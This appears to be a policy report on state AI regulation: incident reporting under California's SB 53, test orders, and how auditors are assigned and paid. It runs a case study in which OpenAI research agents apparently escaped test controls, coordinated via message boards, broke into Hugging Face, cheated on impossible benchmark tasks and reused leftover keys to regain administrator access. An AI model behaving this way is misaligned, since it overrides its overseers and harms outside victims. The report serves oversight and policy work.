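Hugging Face found the attack before OpenAI did. Its investigators had recorded the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service and an outside account that the agents used, so the two companies could match their evidence within a day. Victims are often the best source, but only if the incident has a victim who notices it. Nobody outside OpenAI could have reported the message board in May.

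SB 53 protects whistleblowing by a "covered employee", meaning someone whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must reasonably believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The act protects disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with authority over the problem, but it does not list OES. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give employees who use it monthly updates.

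These protections have gaps, according to the September committee analysis. The late amendments removed contractors, so the act doesn't protect outside red-teamers and auditors. It also doesn't cover engineers whose jobs have nothing to do with safety. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law, but a developer that keeps quiet about an incident outside the definition may not be breaking any law.

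Anyone can file a report through the portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, and Cal OES keeps it confidential. The statute requires Cal OES to review developers' reports but only permits it to review the public's. It also requires the form to include a question about whether the incident involved internal use of a model, which a victim often couldn't answer. Cal OES should probably review every credible report from a victim anyway, because a developer that doesn't know about an incident, or is hiding it, won't report it.

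Suppliers and security researchers may see only a software flaw. OpenAI told JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, about one of the flaws on July 6, ten days before Hugging Face's announcement. Another was later added to the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. If a developer reports several previously unknown flaws in its own testing software, an official could ask how the developer found them.

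Developers also reveal more over time. OpenAI (2026) published its first account on July 21 and added to it on July 29. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI staff told a security conference in early August that the agents had worked together through message boards. The technical report then revealed the events of May. Even the outside investigation left gaps, because its researchers had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company had responded.

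Officials can also find omissions by comparing incident reports with system cards. If a card says that a developer tested a model in an isolated environment, and a later report shows that the model accessed the internet during those tests, an official should ask why the card didn't mention it. OpenAI didn't release its research model, so the model didn't need a transparency report. In such cases, officials have to compare the incident with the developer's internal-use summaries.

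### Deciding which reports need attention first

Neither California's law nor New York's specifies how officials should rank incident reports, and *Trust but Verify* lists this among the choices California must make early. One sensible order is below, with the Hugging Face case as an example. The example assumes that OpenAI had filed a report on July 21.

1. Urgency. Officials should first ask whether the danger is continuing and whether the victims know. By July 21 OpenAI had told Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym from running. However, it did not report all work with the research model's family shut down until July 23, and it found one more version on July 29. An official should therefore have treated the incident as still open. Even without the power to order a shutdown, the office could have made sure that other possible victims received a warning.

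2. Credibility. A developer's admission against its own interest is usually believable, and Hugging Face's matching evidence made this one more so. For an anonymous tip, officials could ask for logs, times and account names that a victim or supplier can confirm. A tip with no documents may still deserve a call to the developer if the danger it describes is urgent.

3. Severity. Officials should consider what the incident could have led to as well as the damage it did. Arnold and Llerena list useful questions, some of them from the researcher Stephen Casper. They include how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the models had, how they differed from released versions, and how much work it took to regain control. An escape from a badly configured test computer is less alarming than one that required several unknown flaws, as this one did.

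4. Recurrence. The same behavior had already appeared in May, June and early July, and OpenAI's staff had dealt with each episode separately. On July 19 a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. A state office could look for similar patterns across companies, which no single developer can do.

5. The earlier risk assessment. Officials should check whether the developer had predicted that its safeguards would prevent this kind of incident. If its latest internal-use summary relied on isolated test environments, that conclusion now needs revision, and so might its conclusions about other models tested in the same way.

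The last check can also point to causes that a short incident report would leave out. OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, about 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents apparently cheated most often when they could not solve a task honestly, so an official could ask which of the developer's other evaluations include tasks that may be impossible.

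The statutes don't require a developer to include most of this in its report, so officials would have to ask for it or use the investigative powers that California's department heads already have.

### What is known about California's filings

Nobody outside the government knows how many incident reports OES has received. The portal page doesn't list the number, and the filings are exempt from public-records requests. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August 10 hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

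From 2027, OES's annual summary for the legislature and governor should help a little. But if only one or two incidents were reported, the office could say very little about them without identifying the company. If none were reported, readers wouldn't know whether nothing had happened, developers had failed to report, or the incidents had fallen outside the definition. The Attorney General must publish a similar annual summary of employees' reports, which could show whether staff are raising concerns that their employers haven't reported.

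New York's office will have more freedom. In its first annual report, due in 2028, it can include any information it considers relevant to frontier model safety and recommend changes to the law. It could therefore discuss a Hugging Face-style attack even if no developer had to report it.

### Whether to widen the definition

In State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on September 18, 2026, Newsom told the Government Operations Agency to work with OES to study a wider definition of critical safety incidents. It would include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those developers had recently disclosed. The agency's recommendations were due to the governor's office by November 16. The order doesn't change the definition, and SB 53 doesn't let OES change it by regulation. The act requires the state's Department of Technology to advise each year on updating the definitions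 of frontier models and developers, but not the definition of critical safety incidents. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

One objection to a wider definition is that a small office would be overwhelmed by trivial cases if developers had to report every attempt by a model to get around a restriction. Models often cheat in tests, and OpenAI reviewed millions of its models' attempts at tasks after the attack. An OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company".

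Before SB 53 passed, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations raised two other concerns. They argued that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days and could face a large fine for a paperwork error. They also warned that criminals or foreign governments might steal sensitive filings from OES. Both concerns would matter more under a wider definition, because developers would file more reports at an earlier stage, sometimes about unfixed flaws.

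Arnold and Llerena suggest that a developer send a short notice while it deals with the incident and a fuller report afterwards, or when officials request one. They would require the short notice for a wide range of incidents and keep the narrow categories for more demanding disclosures. They also suggest letting companies combine and anonymize some reports, so that a company that looks hard for problems doesn't suffer for finding them. The first notice wouldn't need to describe how an attack worked, which should ease the security concern until the affected companies have fixed the flaw.

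The number of reports a state receives depends mostly on which incidents it requires developers to report. A duty to report whenever a model enters another organization's systems without permission would have covered the Hugging Face attack and only a few other publicly known cases in 2026, but the report would have come too late to prevent that attack. If the duty had also covered any model that reached the internet despite controls meant to stop it, the events of May 26 would have been reportable by about June 10, a month before agents broke into Hugging Face.

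A report in June might not have stopped the attack, since OpenAI's incident-response leaders did not yet understand why the message board mattered. Still, a duty to report would have given the team that noticed the problem a reason to tell those leaders. This second trigger would bring in more reports, some about harmless lapses, but writing a short notice of each lapse would be a small burden compared with missing another two months of warnings.

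## Orders for further testing

A test order is a legally binding demand that a developer run a specified new test or let someone else run it. Officials need one when the evidence needed to answer a question doesn't exist yet. OpenAI had no robust test of long-range autonomy when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, so subpoenaing all its records would not have shown whether the model had that ability, but a test order could have required the company to find out.

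Some demands for existing records come close to test orders. If an official suspects that a model cheated on its developer's cyber test, the official can subpoena the old transcripts and have the state's own experts grade them again. That would produce new evidence without a test order. Running the test again with the internet disconnected would need an order.

The law fixes the timing and questions of a scheduled audit in advance, as with the yearly compliance audit that Illinois will require from 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the state can't add a question about a new model's skill in virology or bring the audit forward after a worrying incident.

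Under a voluntary agreement, the developer can refuse testing or set conditions on it. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for example, depended on OpenAI's invitation. A state that buys AI services could make testing a condition of its contracts, but a developer could avoid the test by giving up the sale.

### Whether a state can order a test today

None of the three laws gives officials an express power to order a test. The closest California's SB 53 comes to a testing standard is a sentence that encourages developers to follow industry best practices in their transparency reports but doesn't require it. California's Office of Emergency Services can't fill the gap by regulation. In Illinois, auditors will have access to "all materials reasonably necessary," which may or may not include the model itself. The developer hires the auditors, who check its compliance.

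The ordinary rules of civil lawsuits offer one way around this. In California, a party to a case can ask to inspect, copy, test or sample the other side's documents, objects and electronic data, and New York and Illinois have similar rules. If an Attorney General sued over a model, a court could let the state's experts test it. But the state would have to sue before it had the evidence, and the two sides could argue for months about the terms of the testing.

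New York's law is less clear, because its office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS) can write rules. Section 1429 of the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) authorizes rules to implement the act "as needed". It also lets the office consider new reporting requirements, such as sharing plans and protocols. Davis Wright Tremaine calls this power broad and suggests that DFS may seek a leading role in AI, as it has in cybersecurity.

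The best argument that DFS could create a testing power by rule is the comparison with its 2017 cybersecurity regulation. DFS used its general powers to issue that regulation, which requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have specialists attack their systems at least once a year to look for weaknesses. The list of examples in section 1429 is also open-ended, since it follows the words "including but not limited to".

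The arguments on the other side are better. DFS wrote the cybersecurity rule for firms it licenses and has supervised for decades. Section 1429 refers to reporting and publishing information, and all its examples concern information a company would already have. The act's penalties also don't cover refusing to let a tester in. They apply when a large frontier developer fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework.

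A developer could also rely on *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), in which New York's highest court struck down a state health council's indoor smoking rules. The court held that the council had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature, which had repeatedly failed to agree on the subject. The RAISE Act's history would help a developer make a similar argument. The version Hochul signed in December 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to record tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The legislature removed both requirements three months later.

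DFS therefore probably couldn't create a full test order by rule, but it could, for example, require every large frontier developer to report its model's score on a named test or explain why it hasn't run the test. Because this would be a reporting requirement, a developer that ignored it would have failed to transmit a required document. A developer could still choose not to run the test, but it would have to defend that choice to its regulator.

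### California's proposal

On November 18, 2026, California Governor Newsom released recommendations for new legislation that would require AI companies to let independent testers check their models' safety during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state would set baseline standards, which the companies now set for themselves. California's Government Operations Agency developed the recommendations with four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who works on AI alignment and regulation.

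None of this is law. Newsom leaves office in January, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes over, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

Testing during training would be a large change from SB 53, which requires no public report on an unreleased model, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Under the proposal, an outsider would have tested such a model before its developer used it widely. A test halfway through training can give an early warning, but a low score doesn't show that the finished model will be safe, because later training can add abilities.

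The proposal would create a standing duty on every company, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. A test order instead lets officials respond to something lawmakers didn't foresee. California could have both, but the governor's announcement doesn't specify who would choose the tests or whether officials could add their own.

Finding testers would also take time. In a September order, Newsom asked the agency to study whether large frontier developers should have certified verification organizations "onsite in their labs" to carry out periodic audits and evaluations. The order gives the agency until May 1, 2027 to publish the criteria those organizations must meet, so certified testers would not be available immediately under a law passed in January.

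### What an order has to specify

If an order asked only for "further cybersecurity testing", a developer could satisfy it by repeating an easy test. The table shows what a better order might contain in the earlier hypothetical case. In that case, a developer reported that its model solved 20% of a sample of cyber tasks, an outsider measured 45%, and the developer's capability threshold was 35%.

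| Part of the order | Possible terms |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The two results conflict, and the outsider's is above the developer's threshold |
| Question | Does the model solve more than 35% of the tasks in the pool? |
| Model version | The version that customers use, identified by a digital fingerprint of its weights, and any variant of it that refuses less |
| Access | Outputs with the filters off |
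| Tester | A named independent group; the developer's engineers may check the set-up |
| Deadline | Access within 5 working days, and results within 20 more |
| Security | Testing on the developer's premises, where officials can read the transcripts |
| Cost | The developer pays for computing and staff time; the order caps the tester's fee |
| Consequences | 50 or fewer of 180 tasks solved: the office closes the question. 76 or more: the developer applies the safeguards its framework requires above the threshold. 51 to 75: the tester runs a second batch |

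The cut-offs in the last row come from the range of scores that chance could easily produce if the model's true success rate were exactly 35%:

0.35 ± 1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 180) ≈ 0.35 ± 0.070, or about 50.5 to 75.5 tasks.

A model exactly on the threshold would solve 76 or more tasks about 2.5% of the time, while one with a true rate of 45% would do so about 80% of the time. The order should fix these numbers before the test starts, so that neither side can choose an interpretation after seeing the score. The cut-offs for the two batches combined should be slightly stricter, because testing twice raises the chance of a false alarm.

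In this example, the developer's own framework would require stronger safeguards after a high score, and the law requires the developer to follow its framework. The regulator would therefore not need to issue a mitigation order (a demand that the developer change its model or safeguards, covered in a later section). If the framework promised only "appropriate" measures, a high score might have no clear consequence.

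Conflicting scores shouldn't be the only trigger for an order. An incident could also justify one, and so could a report that leaves out an obvious test or relies on one that leading models have almost completely solved. A state could also choose a few models at random each year, as tax authorities do with returns, so that developers couldn't predict which claims it would check.

Officials should choose the question a test must answer, but not every detail of the method. They could set a minimum effort, such as the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget, and leave the rest to the tester. Without a minimum, a developer that ran the test itself could meet the order with little effort.

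The model may change after the test starts, and METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.2 covered only an early snapshot. An order should therefore require the developer to disclose any later training and let the tester repeat a sample of the tasks on the final version. The deadline also matters, because the company may have already replaced the model if results take more than six months.

The security rules could start from those in the Illinois General Assembly's text, which lets a developer restrict an auditor's note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read material on the developer's premises. A tester would need slightly more freedom, because others can check its conclusions only if it keeps a record of what it did.

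### Levels of access

The right level of access depends on the claim that officials want to check.

| What the tester gets | What it can help show | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The public version, with its safeguards on | Whether the safeguards stop misuse | Small, unless a successful attack leaks |
| A version with filters off and fewer refusals | What the model can do | The tester holds a more dangerous product than the public can get |
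| Permission to train the model further | What it could do after a thief or customer modified it | The modified model may have no safeguards left |
| The model's written reasoning and internal activity | Whether it recognizes tests or hides its abilities | Rivals could copy the model or learn how it works |
| Company records, such as logs of internal use | Whether test conditions match real use | Trade secrets and private data could leak |

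Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that testers who see only a model's outputs will miss problems they could find with access to its internal workings. For example, an outsider with a normal account could not have produced Anthropic's figures on how often its models recognize tests.

Officials should order the least access that would let a tester answer the question at hand, and explain in the order why less would not be enough. To check a developer's claim that its safeguards block requests for help with biological weapons, for example, a tester needs only the public version of the model and plenty of time. Access to the model's internal activity would add risk and cost, and few testers know how to use it.

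### Existing powers to compel tests

Regulators of AI, chemicals and finance already have comparable powers.

| | EU AI Act, Article 92 | US Toxic Substances Control Act, section 4 | UK Financial Services and Markets Act, section 166 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Documents are insufficient to judge compliance, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk | The regulator needs new information to evaluate a chemical, or the chemical may present an unreasonable risk | The regulator wants a report on a subject about which it could demand information |
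| Who does the work | The AI Office, or experts whom the Commission appoints | Companies that make, import or process the chemical, often through hired laboratories | An outside expert whom the regulator approves or appoints |
| Who pays | The Commission pays its experts; the provider bears the cost of giving access | The companies | The firm |
| Time | No fixed limit; the request sets a deadline for access | The order sets a deadline; some animal studies take a year or more | The regulator sets a timetable, usually of months |
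| Challenge | EU courts, within about two months of a binding decision | A federal appeals court, within 60 days | Judicial review, normally within three months |

### Evaluations under the EU AI Act

Article 92 of the EU AI Act is the closest existing precedent, because it was written for general-purpose AI. After consulting a board of representatives from the member states, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether its provider has met its obligations, but only if the documents the office obtained under Article 91 are insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a warning from the act's panel of independent scientists.

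The Commission may ask for access to the model through its programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording is broad enough to cover most of the levels in the table above. The request must meet much the same formal requirements as one under Article 91. A provider that intentionally or negligently refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before asking for access, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards, which could settle some cases without a new test.

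The Commission has had this power only since August 2, 2026, so there is little experience with it. It is also unclear how early a provider could challenge a request for access in court. The EU courts can annul a binding decision and can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, but a provider might have to refuse access and wait for a penalty before it could challenge the request. A state law could avoid this problem by giving the developer a short period to object before the test begins.

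### Test orders for chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act shows how a power to require tests can fail when it is too hard to use. The act, passed in 1976, let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) require companies to test their chemicals, but the agency had to write a formal rule each time. It also had to find either that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk or that people or the environment had substantial exposure to it. EPA often lacked the data to make either finding and wanted the tests in order to get that data.

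In *Chemical Regulation* (2005), the Government Accountability Office reported that EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when the agency began its reviews in 1979. Each rule requiring tests could take 2 to 10 years to complete. Congress changed the law in 2016 so that EPA could instead issue an order when it needed information to evaluate a chemical's risk. In January 2021 the agency used this power to order tests on nine chemicals.

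Several parts of the amended act would suit AI. EPA must explain why it needs new information and how it used what it already had. It must normally begin with simple screening tests and order more advanced ones only if the results justify them. When it chooses a method, it must consider the cost and whether enough laboratories and staff are available. If several companies make the same chemical, one can do the test and the others can reimburse it.

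Courts have not always supported EPA's demands for tests. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1988), a federal appeals court in Washington held that the agency could require a test if it had a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting an unreasonable risk, without showing that the risk was more likely than not. In *Vinyl Institute v. EPA* (2024), the same court threw out an order to test an industrial solvent's effects on birds' reproduction because EPA had not supported its need for the test with substantial evidence. The court ruled more than two years after EPA issued the order.

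An AI model would probably be obsolete after two years of litigation over a testing order, whereas a chemical would be unchanged. A state law could therefore let the regulator order tests on the same low standard of suspicion that EPA uses for chemicals, require it to explain in writing why the tests are needed, and give a court only a week or two to hear an objection.

### Skilled-person reviews in British finance

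Section 166 lets Britain's financial regulators require a report from a "skilled person", such as an accountant, lawyer or consultant. The regulator can approve an expert whom the firm hires, or appoint one itself and charge the firm. It doesn't need proof of wrongdoing, and can use a review to diagnose a problem, monitor a risk, prevent harm or check that a firm has fixed something. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, typically commissions dozens of reviews a year. Reviews cost from tens of thousands of pounds to millions.

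Most of these reviews examine records, interview staff and check a firm's systems, so they resemble an investigation more than a laboratory test. They are a useful model for AI because the expert can answer to the regulator even when the firm pays. If the firm hires the expert, the contract must allow the expert to give information and opinions directly to the regulator. The firm's other service providers must also give the expert reasonable help. If a state used this model, a cloud company hosting a developer's training records might have to cooperate with the tester.

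Firms can't appeal the decision to the specialist tribunal that hears many other disputes with the regulators. They can only challenge it through judicial review, in which a court considers whether the decision was lawful rather than whether it was wise. The regulator usually discusses the scope with the firm first.

A review can still take years and lead to no disciplinary action. In January 2014 the FCA appointed Promontory, a consultancy, to examine how the Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses. Promontory delivered its report in September 2016 and found that inappropriate treatment had been widespread. In July 2018 the FCA announced that it could not discipline the bank, largely because its powers did not cover this kind of commercial lending. An AI test order could have the same problem if the test showed that a model was dangerous and no official had the power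 to respond.

### The argument for compelled testing

The argument for test orders extends the principle of "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), although that report doesn't argue for or against any particular legislation. It has four premises:

1. The developer holds evidence that nobody else can obtain or produce without its help.
2. The developer has reasons to test too little.
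3. Outsiders can test competently.
4. Waiting for a test costs less than being wrong about the risk.

The first premise is mostly true. Only the developer has the unreleased versions of its models, the variants that refuse fewer requests and the logs of internal use. Outsiders can test released products, but only after any danger has reached the public.

Federal testing is the main exception. The federal center CAISI tests some unreleased models under voluntary agreements, so it may already have the evidence a state wants. Testing the same ability again would waste time and give more people access to a dangerous system. But state officials can't use a federal result to check a report unless they can read it, so a sensible law would excuse a developer that could show the state a recent federal result on the same version and question. The three states could also accept each other's tests, so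 that a developer didn't have to repeat the same test for each state.

The second premise needs qualification, because leading developers run many tests and have strong reasons to avoid a disaster. The incentive to test too little is greatest where a high score would be expensive, for example by requiring new safeguards or delaying a release. The state laws add to this incentive by prohibiting false statements, since a developer that never ran a hard test can truthfully write that it found no sign of danger.

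A developer may lack a test because the ability is difficult to measure, rather than because it is acting in bad faith. That difficulty may explain why OpenAI lacks a robust autonomy test. Officials can order a test without knowing the reason, since the order fills the gap either way. If nobody knows how to build the test, however, an order won't help, and the state would do better to pay for research.

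The third premise has good evidence for some abilities, such as CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and the UK AI Security Institute's attack on OpenAI's safeguards. But METR ran out of hard tasks for Mythos 5, and if a regulator orders a test that no outsider can run well, the result could be a low score that reassures people without good reason.

Few people can do this work, and developers, national governments and the EU also want their help. In 2025 the AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help, which suggests that even a large regulator can't do everything itself. A state could save experts' time by copying the chemicals law. The developer would run a test to the state's specification, and one or two outsiders would watch the set-up and grade a sample of transcripts. This would be less independent than a full outside test, but much better than an unchecked summary.

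The fourth premise depends on when the test happens and how large the possible harm is. Testing a released model need not delay anything. For an unreleased model, suppose a two-week delay costs $20 million a day, or $280 million in total. If the possible harm is $1 billion, the minimum property damage in the statutes' definition of catastrophic risk, the test would have to lower its probability by 28 percentage points to be worth the delay. If the harm is $50 billion, a reduction of 0.56 points would be enough. These figures are invented and leave out deaths and the benefits users lose while they wait, but they suggest that officials should delay releases only for the most serious risks and order other tests while the model is in use.

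Ordered testing also creates a risk of leaks, because it could give working attacks, or a version of a model without safeguards, to people who wouldn't otherwise have them. Testing on the developer's premises removes much of this risk, and the state office usually needs only the tester's conclusions and a few selected transcripts, not the attacks. If a state can't arrange secure testing for the most dangerous biological questions, it should leave those tests to a federal laboratory.

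In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the free-market American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey argues that lawmakers should start by requiring transparency, because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. This is a good reason not to write particular benchmarks into a statute, since models may outgrow them within months. The argument is weaker against test orders, because officials can choose a new test for each case.

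## Who does the testing, and who pays

Outsiders who check an AI developer are usually either compliance auditors or safety evaluators. Compliance auditors check whether the company did what it promised and what the law requires, mostly by reading records and interviewing staff. Safety evaluators test the model to find out how dangerous it is. Government laboratories, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also evaluate safety, but they work for the state and taxpayers fund them.

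Auditing and evaluating need different people. An accountant could confirm that a developer ran the virology test its framework promised without knowing whether the test was any good. A virologist could judge the test but might not notice altered records. People often mix up the terms. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes evaluators as professionals who "audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them". That description blurs the two jobs, but developers are indeed usually the customers, which is the main worry about private checkers.

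### The Illinois audit

From January 1, 2028, every large frontier developer that Illinois regulates must hire an independent compliance auditor each year. A company that first qualifies as a large frontier developer around or after that date has 90 days to hire one. The developer chooses and pays the auditor.

Lawyers disagree about what the audit covers. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) says it covers only the section of the law on frontier AI frameworks, while Skadden says it covers all the developer's obligations under the act. On the narrower reading, the auditor wouldn't have to check whether the developer had reported its safety incidents on time. A cautious developer will probably ask for the broader audit.

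The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety, according to Skadden. It must also have no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments. An ordinary audit fee presumably doesn't count as a financial interest, because that would disqualify every paid auditor.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), which analyzes a California bill and surveys other states, lists what the Illinois auditor's report must contain. The report must explain any material deviations from the law and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. It must also name the people who did the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

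The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Officials receive only the redacted copy, and DLA Piper found no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to the full report.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, but technology trade groups opposed the audit as premature because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or accepted safety standards. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, that the law will create demand for auditors, and that checking a company against its own framework is a fairly modest task.

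The reply is convincing about the supply of auditors but less convincing about methods. The center itself notes that some frameworks contain promises too vague to audit, such as "we may also solicit external expert input".

### California's verifiers and auditors

California has started by regulating AI auditors, with two laws that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 (Fox-Sowell 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to hire an IVO or an auditor.

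The legislature had tried to require audits before. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists several bills, on subjects from frontier models to companion chatbots, that lost their audit requirements before they passed. Business groups had argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and had no standards for auditors' conduct. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and how. The two new laws are meant to supply those rules.

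Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO is a private body that California's Government Operations Agency designates as expert in assessing AI risks. Applicants must describe the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider whether they have skilled staff, manage conflicts of interest and stay free of control by the companies they assess. An IVO may accept payment from those companies "at reasonable market rates", but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must write procedures for suspending an IVO, for example after a misleading report or a lapse in cybersecurity.

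The law doesn't set a standard for how safe a model has to be. The version the committee analyzed in July would have created a commission to write safety standards at two levels, but the legislature removed that provision. California will certify an IVO's expertise but let the IVO decide what counts as a serious risk. Each IVO must report to the state once a year, but only on its methods, governance and funding, not on its findings about any developer.

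A developer might still hire an IVO voluntarily. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that met the state's standards is relevant evidence, although it doesn't settle the case.

AB 1405 mainly concerns audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer or carry out such an audit without registering. A test of a model's hacking ability doesn't seem to be such an audit, so a group that only tests models may not need to register. To register, auditors submit a description of their services, standards and methods, but they don't take an exam. The state publishes the description with a notice that it doesn't endorse them.

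Registered auditors may not:

- audit their own work;
- assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the developer on the subject of the audit;
- seek or accept a job with the developer while taking part in the audit.

Earlier versions also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit. Without that rule, an auditor can write a lenient report and then immediately seek a job at the company. Licensed accountants are exempt from the law's independence rules if they follow those of their profession.

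The audit report goes to the developer, not to the state. It must describe any important gaps in the auditor's evidence or access, which would help an official who later obtained the report. The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

California's Executive Order N-9-26 brought both laws' deadlines forward. The agency must publish the IVO criteria by May 1, 2027, instead of January 1, 2028, and open the registry by December 1, 2027, instead of January 1, 2029. The order doesn't change the date of the ban on unregistered auditors, so registration will be optional for the first 13 months.

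The agency estimated that a 2025 version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered a similar cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which would keep out most small research groups.

### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to pay private auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Gujarat required plants that could cause serious pollution to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing a client.

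Four economists, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants and put a random half of them under new rules:

- Plants no longer chose their auditors, who instead got their assignments at random.
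- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of each auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

The remaining plants stayed under the old system, where auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limits. Those auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the old system evidently led ordinary auditors to report falsely, and replacing a few bad ones would not have fixed it.

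The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old rules, a modest average improvement that came mostly from the worst polluters. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment for its regular audits.

The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed to the improvement. This matters because the Illinois audit, SB 813 and AB 1405 include none of the four rules.

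### What would work for AI

Random assignment and central payment could work for AI with few changes. Illinois can already charge large frontier developers fees to cover the cost of administering its law, and it could collect audit fees in the same way. The legislature would first have to change the clause that requires developers to hire their own auditors.

Random assignment works best with a large pool of auditors. Illinois could probably find enough qualified firms for compliance audits. For safety evaluations, an unrestricted draw might send a hacking specialist to judge a claim about biological viruses. The state would have to draw only from evaluators in the relevant specialty and exclude those with conflicts of interest. If only two remained, the developer could easily guess which one would be assigned.

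Spot checks would work for some AI audits. A second auditor could reread a sample of the records used in a compliance audit, and a second tester could rerun a benchmark on a saved copy of the model. The penalty for dishonesty would have to be large, because most false reports would not be rechecked. If a state rechecked one report in five and a false report earned an auditor $1 million in future business, getting caught would have to cost the auditor more than $5 million. Removal from a registry might cost a specialist firm that much, but it might be only a minor loss for a big accounting firm.

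A model's danger is harder to recheck than pollution. In Gujarat, a second team could put an instrument in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. No instrument can measure the probability that a model will help someone build a weapon, and a wrong judgment may go unnoticed for years. Paying evaluators for accuracy wouldn't help much, because if one model in 100 were dangerous, an evaluator who called every model safe would be right 99% of the time.

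A state could instead test the evaluators on models with known problems. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, all with access to the model's weights and training data. The fourth could only query the model and failed. California could set a similar exercise for organizations that apply to become IVOs. This would test an evaluator's skill, but not whether it would report honestly on a paying customer.

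Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants, even shut them down, so the worst polluters had a reason to clean up once auditors began telling the truth. A more accurate report on an AI model would have less effect in a state where no official can act on it.

### Four ways to arrange the work

| Arrangement | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer picks and pays | Illinois audit from 2028 | Simple, and needs little public money | Auditors who want repeat business have a reason to be lenient |
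| State assigns, developers pay | Gujarat's experimental system | The developer can't reward a lenient auditor with more work | Needs several qualified evaluators for each kind of risk |
| State employs the evaluators | AISI | No commercial client | Expensive, and states must compete with AI companies for staff |
| Evaluators work inside the company | California's ASSURE Act (proposed) | They can see unreleased models and everyday practice | They may come to identify with the people they work beside |

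A state could combine the last arrangement with any of the others, since it concerns where evaluators work rather than who pays them.

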